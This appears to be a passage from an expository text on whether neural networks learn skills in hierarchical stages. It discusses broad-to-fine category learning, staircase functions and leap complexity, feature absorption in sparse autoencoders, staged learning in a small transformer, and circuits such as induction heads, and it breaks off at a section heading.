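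With D₁ = 2 and D₂ = 1, this is 0.18 when a tenth of the networks have made the transition and 0.5 when half have. The peak should be largest for the examples that the transition affects most.

To check that this measure of influence reflects a real effect, the researchers removed one item and retrained the network. The resulting changes in loss followed a similar pattern over time. Removing items only for short periods had the largest effect when the influence was at its peak. This is good evidence that the timing of an example matters in this network, but it doesn't show that a broad distinction is a prerequisite for a fine one, because the experiments withheld items rather than distinctions.

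Lee and colleagues then measured influence in Pythia, a family of open language models with saved copies from throughout training. At first, training on opening delimiters, such as opening brackets, helped the model learn about closing ones, and vice versa. Later, training on either kind hindered learning about the other. This would make sense if the model first learned what the two have in common and then how they differ. Influence among words that repeat an earlier pattern rose from about step 128, peaked at around step 30,000 and then fell. In another experiment, giving extra weight to such patterns helped the model learn to continue them faster, and it helped much more when the ability was just starting to form than before that point.

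These results show that influence changes as language models train, but they concern punctuation and repetition, not categories such as animal and bird. Lee and colleagues also note that their theory describes an idealised form of learning and that its connection to gradient descent is still incomplete.

### Nonlinear networks and language models

Researchers first found the broad-to-fine order in nonlinear networks, before anyone had the formula. In simulations by Rogers and McClelland, a nonlinear network first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. Saxe and colleagues reproduce these simulations for comparison. Nonlinear networks can learn in the order the formula predicts, though its exact times don't apply to them.

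Networks trained on photographs also end up with a hierarchy of objects. *Semantic Relatedness Emerges in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Designed for Object Recognition* reports that the hierarchy in such networks was very similar to the one in WordNet, a database that arranges words into categories and subcategories, although nobody had taught the networks these relations. However, a hierarchy in a trained network doesn't show which level the network learned first.

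The evidence on whether language models learn broad categories before fine ones is mixed. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies singular values to language, with next-word prediction as the task. In a set of simple stories, combining the two strongest distinctions picked out verbs, and weaker ones divided words into finer groups. The paper also reports that models learn broader categories faster.

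*Learning to Read Out* (2026) found no clear sequence of stages in Pythia. It tested when a simple classifier could first recognise 35 categories of words from a model with 160 million parameters. All 35 became recognisable between training steps 128 and 1,000, 19 of them at step 256. In a model with a billion parameters, the range was steps 128 to 2,000. But the tests used only a few saved copies from this period, so they could have missed some categories being learned before others.

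*How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) reports what looks like the opposite order in a model trained on English and Japanese, where components that responded to particular words or word pieces came before components for more abstract concepts. This need not contradict Saxe and colleagues, whose network received each item as a ready-made input. A language model has to learn that different words, in different languages, refer to similar things. It could learn about individual words before it connects them, and still learn to distinguish animals from plants before it distinguishes birds from fish.

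### Directions for animals and birds

Other researchers look for a category hierarchy in the geometry of a trained model. They represent each concept as a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. Suppose "animal" is (1, 0), "bird" is (1, 1) and "fish" is (1, −1). Getting from animal to bird means adding (0, 1), which is at right angles to the animal arrow. Changing bird into fish changes only the second number, so the animal part stays the same.

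Kiho Park and colleagues proposed that language models represent hierarchical concepts in this way. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) found roughly this pattern at every layer of the models it examined. It measured the cosine between broader and narrower concepts, which is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles. The cosine averaged about 0.72, close to the 0.71 between (1, 0) and (1, 1). The step from the broader concept to the narrower one was roughly perpendicular to the broader concept.

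Park and colleagues argued that the pattern exists because it lets a model change one property of a concept without disturbing the others. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offered a simpler explanation. Words that are close together in WordNet, such as "bird" and "animal", tend to appear near each other in text more often than distant ones do. They proved that, under certain conditions, this tendency alone makes the broadest distinctions among words the strongest.

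Their calculation uses eigenvalues, which play the same role as singular values. For words about organisms, they found that the measure of how often two words occur together falls with the distance d between them in WordNet roughly as 1.967 × exp(−1.235d). Applied to the seven words organism, plant, animal, flower, tree, bird and fish, this curve gives a strength of about 2.7 for the distinction between plants and animals and about 1.8 for the distinction between birds and fish.

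Nava and Wyart confirmed the pattern in word2vec, a simple method that derives a vector for each word from the words that appear near it, and in the vectors that Google's language model Gemma 2B uses to predict the next word. Vectors calculated from the fitted curve alone also reproduced the nearly right angles that Park and colleagues had found. The pattern therefore doesn't require any mechanism in the model for handling hierarchies.

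A model could still use the pattern, whatever its origin. A researcher could test this by replacing the bird part of an internal vector with the fish part and checking whether the model still treats the result as an animal. Nava and Wyart compared vectors after training, so their results don't show that Gemma learned the broad distinctions first. They say that extending their theory to how transformers learn remains an open problem.

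### Feature absorption

The tools used to look for general and specific concepts inside a model can also give misleading results. One popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express the model's activity as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a long list. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one concept, such as "animal" or "bird". Training penalizes both errors in reproducing the activity and the use of many features.

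The second penalty creates a problem when one concept includes another. Suppose a model represents a bird as (1, 1). The autoencoder can reproduce this with an animal feature, (1, 0), and a separate feature for what distinguishes birds, (0, 1). But it can also use a bird feature that points towards (1, 1), which is just as accurate and needs one feature instead of two. The animal feature will then respond to dogs and fish but not to birds. *A is for Absorption* (2024) calls this feature absorption, because the specific feature absorbs the general one, and proves that the penalty favours it in a simple case like this one.

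When the animal feature doesn't activate for canaries, the model's own activity still contains the animal part, and only the autoencoder's description leaves it out. A researcher who looked only at the feature might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat canaries as animals. The order reported for the bilingual model calls for caution too, because that study tracked sparse-autoencoder features during training, and a change in the features might come from the model or from how the autoencoder describes it.

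The opposite can also happen, when one general feature replaces several specific ones and the details are lost. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls this absorption and calculates when it gives a lower loss. Suppose k specific concepts from one family are active, each feature used adds λ to the loss, and each omitted detail adds α². Separate features add kλ in total, while one shared feature adds λ + kα², so the shared feature gives the lower loss when λ is larger than α²k/(k − 1). With three concepts and α = 0.5, the boundary is λ = 0.375. In tests on artificial data, the switch to a shared feature occurred within 15% of the predicted value in all 30 cases.

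Absorption also makes it harder to identify which specific features belong to which general ones. One common method assumes that a specific feature is active only when its general feature is, but this assumption fails when the specific feature absorbs the general one. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) consider a pattern of joint activity insufficient evidence of a hierarchy, so in *Tree SAE* they add a requirement about how the two features together reproduce the model's activity. Their autoencoder found more hierarchical pairs than existing autoencoders did. But it is designed to look for a tree, so finding one is weaker evidence that the model itself uses a tree.

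### Top-down learning and bottom-up building

The network of Saxe and colleagues learns a category hierarchy from the top down, whereas the three conditions for a higher-order action describe building from the bottom up. The two might be compatible if the broad distinction is a building block for the fine one. The network is simple enough to test this by calculation.

The broad distinction normally comes first because it is stronger, but the fine one doesn't depend on it. Removing the properties that items share (growing, moving and having roots) from the first table leaves each item with only its own property and makes every singular value 1. The distinction between animals and plants then no longer comes first, but the one between canary and salmon still reaches half strength at 3.45 τ.

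The trained network doesn't meet the definition or organisation condition either. If a researcher silences the direction in the hidden layer that separates animals from plants, the network predicts moving equally strongly for all four items. It still predicts flying more strongly for the canary than for the salmon, by the same amount as before. Each distinction therefore contributes to the output without using the result of the other. The network has learned from hierarchical data in stages and in a fixed order, but it hasn't acquired a mechanism in which one level builds on another.

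Definitions of categories can also run in either direction. We can define a bird as an animal with feathers, which relies on the general category, or define animals as birds, fish, mammals and so on, which relies on the specific ones. Learning broad categories first matches the learning order implied by the first definition and contradicts the order implied by the second. As with multiplication, a definition alone doesn't determine what the learner uses.

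A child who can make both distinctions may still be unable to combine them. To solve Piaget's class-inclusion problem by reasoning about the categories, a child has to count the roses as flowers while comparing them with all the flowers. Combining the distinctions is a better candidate for a higher-order action than making either one alone.

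## Skills that can only be learned after other skills

Saxe and colleagues' network learns to tell animals from plants before it learns to tell canaries from salmon, but it could learn the finer distinction without the broader one. In some part-whole tasks, however, a network may learn a complex skill quickly if its training also includes simpler ones, but fail to learn it at all without them.

### Learning one input at a time

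Suppose a network receives 100 inputs, each of them randomly 1 or −1, and has to predict a number that depends on only three of them:

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

It has no information about which three inputs matter. *The staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2021) calls a sum like this a staircase because each term adds one input to the previous term.

At first, only x₁ helps predict the answer. The answer averages 1 when x₁ is 1 and −1 when x₁ is −1, but it averages 0 for either value of x₂ or x₃. Gradient descent therefore strengthens the connections from x₁. A unit that turns negative sums into zero and has a large positive weight on x₁ is active only when x₁ is 1, so its weights change only in response to those examples. In these examples the answer is 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃, so x₂ now helps too. When a unit is active only if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, the answer in the examples that change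 its weights is 2 + x₃, so x₃ also becomes useful.

If the answer is just x₁x₂x₃, there is no first step to learn, because the average answer is still 0 when any one or two inputs are fixed. With 100 inputs, a trial-and-error search for the right product would have 161,700 sets of three to check. For the staircase, the search could check 100 inputs, then 99, then 98, because the shorter terms make it possible to find the inputs one at a time, as the clicks do for the dials on Simon's safe.

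Abbe and colleagues trained the same five-layer network, with the same settings, separately on a ten-step staircase function of 30 inputs and on the staircase's last term alone, which is a product of ten inputs. The network learned the staircase almost perfectly, picking up the terms in order of length, but did no better than guessing on the last term alone.

This comparison resembles the test of withholding practice on a part. The network never learned the tenth term without the nine shorter ones, so the shorter terms were prerequisites and did not just happen to come first. But they are prerequisites only for this way of learning. If we write 0 for 1 and 1 for −1, the product depends only on whether the sum of the relevant inputs is odd or even. Someone who knew this could identify those inputs by solving simultaneous equations, with little more than one example per input.

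The result also shows that one task can be a prerequisite for another at the same order of hierarchical complexity, as Commons defines it. Under his rule, x₁x₂x₃ is a chain, because one can multiply the three numbers in any sequence, so its order is no higher than that of x₁x₂.

### Leap complexity

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure how large a step a target requires. (SGD is gradient descent that uses one or a few examples at a time.) To find a target's leap, list its terms in some order and count how many new inputs each term introduces. The largest of these counts is the leap for that order, and the leap of the target is the smallest value that any order gives. If S₁ to S_m are the sets of inputs in the terms, and π is an order, then

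Leap = min over π of max over i of |S_π(i) \ (S_π(1) ∪ … ∪ S_π(i−1))|

In x₁ + x₁x₂x₃, the first term introduces one input and the next introduces two, so the leap is 2.

The researchers conjecture that the number of training steps grows roughly as d^max(leap − 1, 1), where d is the number of inputs and each step uses a new example. Each step takes work proportional to d, so the total time grows as d^max(leap, 2). The table gives these values for d = 100. The values omit constants and logarithmic factors, so they are useful for comparing targets but don't predict how long a particular run will take.

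| Target | Leap | Steps | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | 2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | 10 billion | 1 trillion |

Adding x₁x₂x₃ to the last target gives the network more to learn, but it cuts the number of steps by a factor of a million.

Only part of this is proved. In *The merged-staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) had already proved that a very wide network with one hidden layer can learn a target from a number of examples proportional to d only if the target's leap is 1, and that a leap of 1 is enough except in rare special cases. Methods that don't adapt their features to the data need on the order of d³ examples for both the staircase and x₁x₂x₃.

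For larger leaps, the 2023 proof covers networks with one hidden layer, inputs that follow a bell curve, and sums in which each product contains the previous one. It also assumes a modified training procedure in which the hidden layer learns first, with limits on its weights, and the output layer learns afterwards. For inputs of ±1, Abbe and colleagues also proved a lower limit of about d^leap for methods that learn only from noisy averages of the answer multiplied by some function of the inputs. The claim about ordinary training, deeper networks and other targets remains a conjecture.

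Their simulations support this. In one simulation with 100 inputs, the terms of the target function introduced one, four, four and five new inputs in turn. The loss fell in steps, with a plateau while the network learned each new group of inputs. In deeper networks, the plateaus became more pronounced as the number of inputs grew.

The conjecture also depends on the network seeing each example only once. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches* shows that this matters.

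*The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) reports that two passes over the same batch are enough for gradient descent to start learning many targets that aren't staircases. This doesn't refute the conjecture, which is about training on new examples at every step, but it means a large leap is an obstacle to that procedure and not to neural networks in general.

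### Order without levels

The proofs cover networks with one hidden layer, where no hidden unit receives the output of another, so the network can't compute x₁x₂ in one unit and pass it to a second unit that multiplies it by x₃. Instead, the stronger connections from x₁ and x₂ carry over from the shorter terms. The trained network therefore doesn't compute the terms in a hierarchy, even though it has to learn them in order.

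The leap also does not measure how many levels a target has. The sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has a leap of 1, although it contains no products of two or three inputs. The network can learn which inputs matter from the single-input terms alone, and can then fit the four-input product without first learning shorter ones.

The proof in the 2021 paper is for a different kind of network, which has many layers and whose units each square a weighted sum. Since the inputs are ±1, (x₁x₂ + x₃)² = 2 + 2x₁x₂x₃, so a unit that receives x₁x₂ from an earlier layer can produce the longer product x₁x₂x₃. But Abbe and colleagues trained this network one layer at a time, so the training procedure ensured that lower layers learned first.

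For some targets, a network needs many layers. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, study sums that combine products in pairs. With eight inputs, the levels are:

- x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈
- x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈
- x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈

The target adds the three lines together, weighted so that each contributes equally. Doubling the number of inputs adds one level, so 1,024 inputs give ten levels. Ren and colleagues prove that a network with one more layer than the target has levels can learn it efficiently. Each layer multiplies products from earlier layers, keeps the results that help predict the answer and discards the rest. They also prove that a network with a fixed number of layers can't even approximate the target once there are enough inputs, unless it is impractically wide or has very large weights.

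This links levels in a task to levels in a mechanism much more closely. However, the impossibility proof assumes smooth units, so it doesn't cover the common kind that turns negative sums into zero. It also shows only that some depth is necessary, not that every successful network builds the same products. The training again goes layer by layer, so the order of learning is built in.

### The Random Hierarchy Model

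In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) trained all the layers of their networks together on artificial data with a known hierarchy. Their Random Hierarchy Model generates each example by replacing a class with a group of high-level features, then replacing each of these with a group of lower-level features, and so on. Each replacement is one of several equivalent groups, which the researchers call synonyms.

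Here is a small example with two levels:

| Symbol | Can become |
|---|---|
| Class 1 | AB or CA |
| Class 2 | BC or AA |
| A | pq or rr |
| B | qp or pp |
| C | qr or rp |

Class 1 could become AB, and AB could then become pqqp or rrpp. The network is given only the lower-case letters and has to output the class. It could work backwards, first mapping pq and rr to A, and qp and pp to B, and then mapping AB to class 1. This always works because no pair has two meanings.

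With n classes, m synonyms for each symbol, L levels and groups of two, there are d = 2^L letters in each example and n × m^(d − 1) possible examples. With eight classes, eight synonyms and three levels, that is about 16.8 million. Cagnetta and colleagues found that networks with more layers than the data had levels needed only about

n × m^L

examples, or 4,096 in this case. Networks with a single hidden layer, which the researchers tested on two levels, learned the task only from a substantial fraction of all possible examples. Depth alone was not enough, though. Deep networks also failed to learn efficiently when the researchers set them up so that their internal features barely changed during training.

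The formula follows from how the network can discover synonyms. In the small example, any string that begins with qp or pp belongs to class 2, because only class 2 can begin with B. The two pairs therefore have the same statistical relation to the classes. If v is the number of symbols at each level, the relative size of this signal is about (m^L/mv)^(−1/2). With P training examples, random variation in the counts has a relative size of about (P/nmv)^(−1/2). The signal becomes detectable once the two sizes are equal, which gives P = n × m^L.

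Cagnetta and colleagues chose rules that removed these hints by making every low-level pair equally common in every class. Deep networks then did little better than guessing, even with over 90% of the possible examples, though the data still had all their levels. As with x₁x₂x₃, a hierarchy in the task doesn't help a network that has no way to tell whether it has learned a part correctly.

To see what the layers represented, the researchers replaced groups of features with synonyms and measured how much each layer's activity changed. In networks that had learned the task, swapping the lowest-level synonyms hardly changed activity from the second layer on, swapping synonyms one level up hardly changed it from the third layer on, and so on. This is good evidence that the mechanism itself has levels. Each layer receives only the output of the one before, so if the second layer responds the same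 way to pq and rr, later layers can use only the fact that the pair stands for A.

The researchers compared networks after training them on different numbers of examples, and all the levels appeared at about the same number. This comparison can't show whether the networks learned the lower level first during training.

### Stages in a small transformer

Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025) followed learning over time in *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*. They trained a four-layer transformer with about 2 million parameters on Alchemy, a game in which potions turn one stone into another. Each round uses eight of 108 possible stones, arranged like the corners of a cube. A potion moves a stone along an edge in a fixed direction, and another potion reverses the move. The model sees examples from a new round and must predict a potion's result.

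In the decomposition task, each example shows the result of two to five potions in a row, and the question is about a single potion. The model learned this in three stages:

- It limited its answers to the eight stones in the round.
- It limited them further to the four stones that the potion could produce.
- It chose the right one of the four.

Guessing among eight stones gives 12.5% accuracy, and the model stayed at this level for a long time before it began to narrow its answers to four. The plateau lasted longer when each example contained more potions. Saha and colleagues looked for a smaller step during the plateau, such as narrowing the answers to six stones, but found none. In the reverse task, where the examples showed single potions and the question was about two to five in a row, longer sequences did not delay learning.

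The order of these stages could be another of Brainerd's measurement sequences, since the right stone is always one of the four and one of the eight. The researchers partly avoided this by splitting the accuracy into separate factors:

P(right stone) = P(one of the eight) × P(one of the four, if one of the eight) × P(right stone, if one of the four)

During the plateau, the product is 1 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. The last two factors can rise in either order, so the order in which they rise is an empirical finding.

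In another version of the task, the examples left out one pair of potions, which divided the cube into two halves. The question was about one of the missing potions, so the answer was always in the other half. The model first learned which stone was right within the correct half, and only later learned to pick that half, which is the opposite of the order one might expect.

Each stone has a reward value that limits which stones can be next to it, and the model used this as a shortcut, learning to choose among the likely neighbours before it learned to pick the correct half. Two of the three true neighbours were in the wrong half, so for a while it picked the correct half less often than chance. When Saha and colleagues hid the reward value of the stone in the question during testing, the ability to pick the correct half appeared first. So neither skill was a prerequisite for the other, and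 their order depended on what information the model could use.

### Freezing layers and runs that stalled

The researchers tested whether later stages depended on continued changes in particular layers by freezing one layer at a time, at different points in training, while the rest of the model kept learning. Freezing a transformer layer soon after the model had learned to choose among the eight stones often delayed the later stages and sometimes prevented them. Freezing the same layer late enough made no noticeable difference. Freezing the embedding, which turns each word of the input into numbers, usually had less effect.

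The freezing experiment shows that the later skills require further changes in these layers. Saha and colleagues describe this as causal evidence for the order of the stages, but it doesn't show that the later skills require the earlier one, because a frozen layer can't learn anything new, whatever the model already knows. A better test would allow only the eight stones as answers from the start. If choosing among the eight is a prerequisite, the model should then learn the later skills sooner.

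The researchers ran each task 54 times, using three random starts for each of 18 combinations of settings, and stopped each run after 1,000 passes through the training data. Every run learned to choose among the eight stones, but many did not complete the later stages. The table shows the approximate share that did.

| Task | Second stage | Third stage |
|---|---|---|
| Missing potions | 100% | 7% |
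| Single potions to sequences of 2 | 100% | 30% |
| Single potions to sequences of 3 | 100% | 48% |
| Single potions to sequences of 4 | 98% | 70% |
| Single potions to sequences of 5 | 100% | 30% |
| Sequences of 2 to single potions | 100% | 100% |
| Sequences of 3 to single potions | 72% | 44% |
| Sequences of 4 to single potions | 88% | 30% |
| Sequences of 5 to single potions | 37% | 13% |

The researchers based their main description of the stages on the fastest successful run from each random start, so it describes what happens when learning succeeds rather than what usually happens. The unsuccessful runs also showed stages, but in some runs with sequences of five, the last two stages came in the opposite order. Some of the unsuccessful runs might have succeeded with more training.

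### Independent skills or falling dominoes

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed that a network's knowledge consists of many discrete skills, or quanta, and that the network learns the most frequently used ones first because they reduce the loss most. If so, the average loss can fall smoothly even if the network acquires each skill suddenly.

Suppose that a fraction 1/(k(k + 1)) of the examples need skill number k, so half need the most common skill, a sixth need the next and a twelfth need the one after that. If the network fails every example whose skill it lacks, its error rate after learning the n most common skills is 1/(n + 1). The first skill lowers the error from 100% to 50%, which is easy to see on a graph, but the hundredth lowers it by only about 0.01 percentage points, which is hard to see.

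*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) describes a different pattern, the domino effect, in which a network starts to make progress on one skill just as it finishes another. It occurs when networks learn several problems like x₁x₂x₃ at once. The paper suggests that this may happen because one skill is much more common than the other, or because one depends on the other. It then presents three models of the effect, in decreasing detail. The first describes learning geometrically, the second describes it as the allocation of a limited resource, and the third includes only the fact that skills are learned one after another.

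If skill A is more common than skill B, all these accounts predict that A comes first. Removing A from training, while keeping the number of examples of B the same, would help to tell them apart:

| Relation between A and B | What happens to B without A |
|---|---|
| They are independent | The network learns it at the same time |
| They compete for a limited resource | The network learns it sooner |
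| B depends on A | The network learns it later or never |

Only the last result would show that A is a prerequisite. The staircase experiment gave this result, but most observations of skills appearing one after another fit all three rows.

Researchers have to measure skills separately to find out whether a smooth average hides sudden jumps. Michaud and colleagues did this with an artificial mixture of problems like x₁x₂x₃, and the loss on each problem dropped suddenly while the average fell smoothly. This shows that averaging can hide jumps, but they had defined the skills themselves. In ordinary text, nobody knows the list of skills in advance. Someone who divides the examples in enough ways will find some group on which the loss drops suddenly, so a convincing test would have to specify the groups beforehand.

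A learning curve can also be smooth simply because each leap is small. In one of the 2023 simulations, a network learned x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ without any visible plateaus because there was little delay between learning one term and the next.

### Whether earlier skills survive

Stage theories also require earlier skills to last. A girl who has learned to solve 3 × (4 + 1) should still be able to add. In the staircase experiments, the target contains the shorter terms throughout, so training corrects the network whenever it starts to lose one of them.

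If training continued with x₁x₂x₃ as the only target, the terms x₁ and x₁x₂ in the network's output would become errors, together adding 2 to the mean squared error, and gradient descent would remove them. The network would lose the earlier skills, but it could keep the strong connections from x₁ and x₂ that it formed while learning them, because it would still need those connections to compute the longer product.

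The 2025 Alchemy experiments provide some evidence that earlier skills survive when training continues to require them. The model kept choosing one of the eight stones almost every time while it learned to choose more precisely among them. Saha and colleagues also tested models that had learned the task with missing potions. When they hid the reward value of the stone in the question, accuracy fell but stayed above 40%. The models were still better at picking the correct half of the stones than at picking the right stone within it, so the broader skill could work without the finer one.

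The 2026 construction by Ren and colleagues preserves earlier skills by design, because each new layer adds to the products that earlier layers found. Kobayashi and colleagues also had to freeze their first network before a second one could learn to direct it. But freezing a layer of the Alchemy model too early prevented further progress. Freezing worked for Kobayashi and colleagues because their second network was still free to learn, whereas the Alchemy model had to learn new skills by changing the same layers that held the old ones.

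None of these experiments removed the earlier tasks from training. Doing so would be a harder test, and researchers could then measure how well the network still performs those tasks and how quickly it relearns them. If its performance collapsed but it relearned the tasks much faster than it first learned them, it would have lost the skills but kept some of their parts.

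## Circuits built from simpler circuits in trained networks

A network in the staircase experiments could need the short products to learn the long one, yet not compute the long one from them. To find out whether a trained network uses one ability as part of another, researchers have to trace the connections between its components. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them. A feature is whatever a unit or combination of units responds to, such as a curve or a wheel.

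### A car made of wheels and windows

Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a network trained to sort photographs into categories, including about a hundred kinds of dog. It is a convolutional network, so each unit applies the same weights to every small patch of the picture. The unit has a separate weight for each feature from the previous layer at each position in the patch, so the weights show which features matter to the unit and where in the patch they matter.

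One unit in a middle-to-late layer detects cars. It responds to windows at the top of its patch and wheels at the bottom. (*Zoom In An Introduction to Circuits*, a reader's summary of the work, lists the car's body as a third part.) A simplified version uses the same calculation as the snake's AND cell, but each part has to be in the right place. If the window and wheel detectors each give 10 when they find their feature, the unit computes:

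car = f(windows at the top + wheels at the bottom − 10)

An ordinary car gives 10 + 10 − 10 = 10. A car with its wheels at the top and its windows at the bottom gives f(−10) = 0, although both detectors still work.

The car detector is a better example of non-arbitrariness than the snake's AND cells, for which "heat and light" and "light and heat" were the same. It treats wheels and windows differently, and its weights show the difference. A researcher could confirm this by moving the wheel detectors' activity to the top of the patch and the window detectors' activity to the bottom, then checking that the car detector stops responding. This would be cleaner than showing the network an upside-down car, because turning a photograph over also changes how the windows look.

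The organisation condition is easy to meet here, since a unit's only inputs are the outputs of the layer before. It is harder to establish that those inputs really stand for wheels and windows. In a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 units quite well. The best evidence that such descriptions are accurate comes from curve detectors. Following their account of how the network detects curves, the team hand-set the weights of hundreds of units over five layers, using a small program, and the result behaved much like the original. The arrangement they described is therefore enough to detect curves, though the trained units also have many small weights that nobody has explained.

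Signals in this network only travel forward, so removing the car detector can't damage the wheel detectors. Any such network automatically passes half of the definition test. To test the other half, a researcher has to remove a part and see whether the whole fails. Olah describes such a test on a different circuit. When the team removed a unit that detects a right-facing head and neck, the network misclassified animals facing right.

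That unit belongs to a circuit with several levels, which the snake's AND cells alone could not form. Over three layers, the network detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads in separate pathways, each of which inhibits the other. Later units then respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues were surprised that gradient descent produced this, because the network could instead have learned to detect a jumble of eyes, fur and snout in any position. They add that the eyes, fur and snout also influence the later head detectors by more direct routes that skip levels.

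The researchers examined a finished network, so their findings don't show that the wheel detector developed first. Olah's talk lists how circuits develop during training as an open question.

### Cars stored among dogs

In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs, rather than giving it a dedicated unit. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and suggest that it lets a network represent more features than it has units. The network can still recover both features later, as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

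For example, two units can hold three features if each feature is an arrow pointing 120 degrees away from the other two. To read a feature, a later unit measures how far the activity points along that feature's arrow. When only the first feature is present, the reading is 1 for that feature and −0.5 for the other two, and f turns the negative readings into zero. When two features are present, the reading for each is only 0.5. With more units the interference can be much smaller, because a space with many dimensions can fit very many arrows almost at right angles to each other.

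Superposition makes the definition test harder to interpret. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If removing it harmed recognition of both cats and cars, this would not show that either ability depends on the other. Connections are ambiguous too, because the weight between two units with five meanings each could serve any of 25 pairs of meanings. Researchers can remove a direction in the network's activity instead of a unit, but they first have to find the right direction.

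### How attention works

The second circuit is in transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running set of numbers for each one. Components called attention heads move information between tokens. At each token, a head computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To decide how much information token i should receive from token j, it multiplies the matching numbers in i's query and j's key and adds up the products. It then turns these scores into weights that add up to 1:

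a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m)

Here m runs over the tokens up to and including i. The head sums the values in these proportions, Σ_j a_ij v_j, and adds a transformed version of the result to token i's running set. If one token scores 5 and nine others score 0, the first gets about 94% of the weight. Researchers then say the head attends to that token.

Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the text has just reached "Mrs" again. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers can predict "Dursley":

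- At "Dursley", a previous-token head in an early layer attends to the token before it and records that this token was "Mrs".
- At the second "Mrs", the induction head, in a later layer, has a query that matches keys recording "the token before me was Mrs". It therefore attends to "Dursley".
- The induction head copies what it finds there, which makes "Dursley" more likely as the next token.

In general, when A appears again after an earlier A B, the two heads predict B. This works for any A and B, even in random text, so the heads are not recalling word pairs from training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the connection between the heads K-composition, because the first head's output changes the keys, which determines where the second head attends.

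A one-layer transformer can't do this, because a head's score depends only on the contents of the two tokens' running sets. Without an earlier head, the set at "Dursley" has no information about what came before it.

### Testing the induction circuit

The induction circuit meets the organisation condition, and the evidence for this is very good in small models. Olsson and colleagues could read the mechanism from the weights of small attention-only transformers. One could also test the mechanism by changing the record at "Dursley" from "Mrs" to "Mr". The induction head should attend to "Dursley" after "Mr" and no longer after "Mrs".

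The order of the heads also matters, since the induction head would have nothing to read if it came first. A more specific test of whether the circuit's structure is arbitrary would be to make the first head record the token two places back instead of one. If the story contains "Mrs Dursley was", the circuit should then predict "was" after a later "Mrs".

Olsson and colleagues also found signs of a second mechanism for the same task in GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI. An early head at the second "Mrs" attends to the first "Mrs" and copies its position. The induction head then adds one to this position and attends to the token there. Both mechanisms have two steps, but the first looks up what came before each token, while the second calculates a position.

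Olsson and colleagues tested whether models depend on induction heads by removing heads one at a time, more than 50,000 times in all. They measured how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In small attention-only models, almost all of this improvement came from induction heads. The evidence was weaker in small models that also had ordinary layers of units. They did not remove heads from their largest models, which had up to 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights).

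A high score on this measure doesn't always mean that a model is better at using its context. Removing most of the other heads raised the score, because the model became worse at ordinary prediction and so gained more from repeated text.

### The sudden change in training

The same team followed 34 transformers through training and compared their loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. In a narrow window, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, the loss at the 500th token went from less than 0.15 below the loss at the 50th to about 0.4 below it, and the gap then stayed at that size. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right token, a gap of 0.4 means that this probability is typically about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump. Models with one layer developed no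 induction heads, and their gap grew much less. The team had only 14 or 15 saved copies of each larger model from training, so the shape of those models' curves is less certain.

Some predictions got worse after the change. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs" is followed twice by "Dursley" and then by "Potter". A model became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", as one would expect if it had begun to rely on induction.

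That two things appear together doesn't show that one causes the other, and ablation doesn't settle this either. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, removing an induction head from a finished model shows only that the behaviour depends on it at that point in training, not that the circuit's formation caused the ability to develop. Olsson and colleagues therefore intervened in the formation itself. They let each head mix the key of a token with the key of the token before:

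k_j ← s k_j + (1 − s) k_(j−1)

where the model learns s, a number between 0 and 1. This gives the induction head the information that it would otherwise need a previous-token head to supply. One-layer models now developed the improvement, and models with two layers developed it earlier than usual.

This resembles Siegler's experiment in which five-year-olds learned from conflict problems once he had taught them to notice distance. In both cases, supplying the missing part made the full ability appear earlier. But the modified one-layer models had no previous-token head in an earlier layer, so the circuit needs the information such a head provides but can get it without a separate lower-level component.

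### What has to form first

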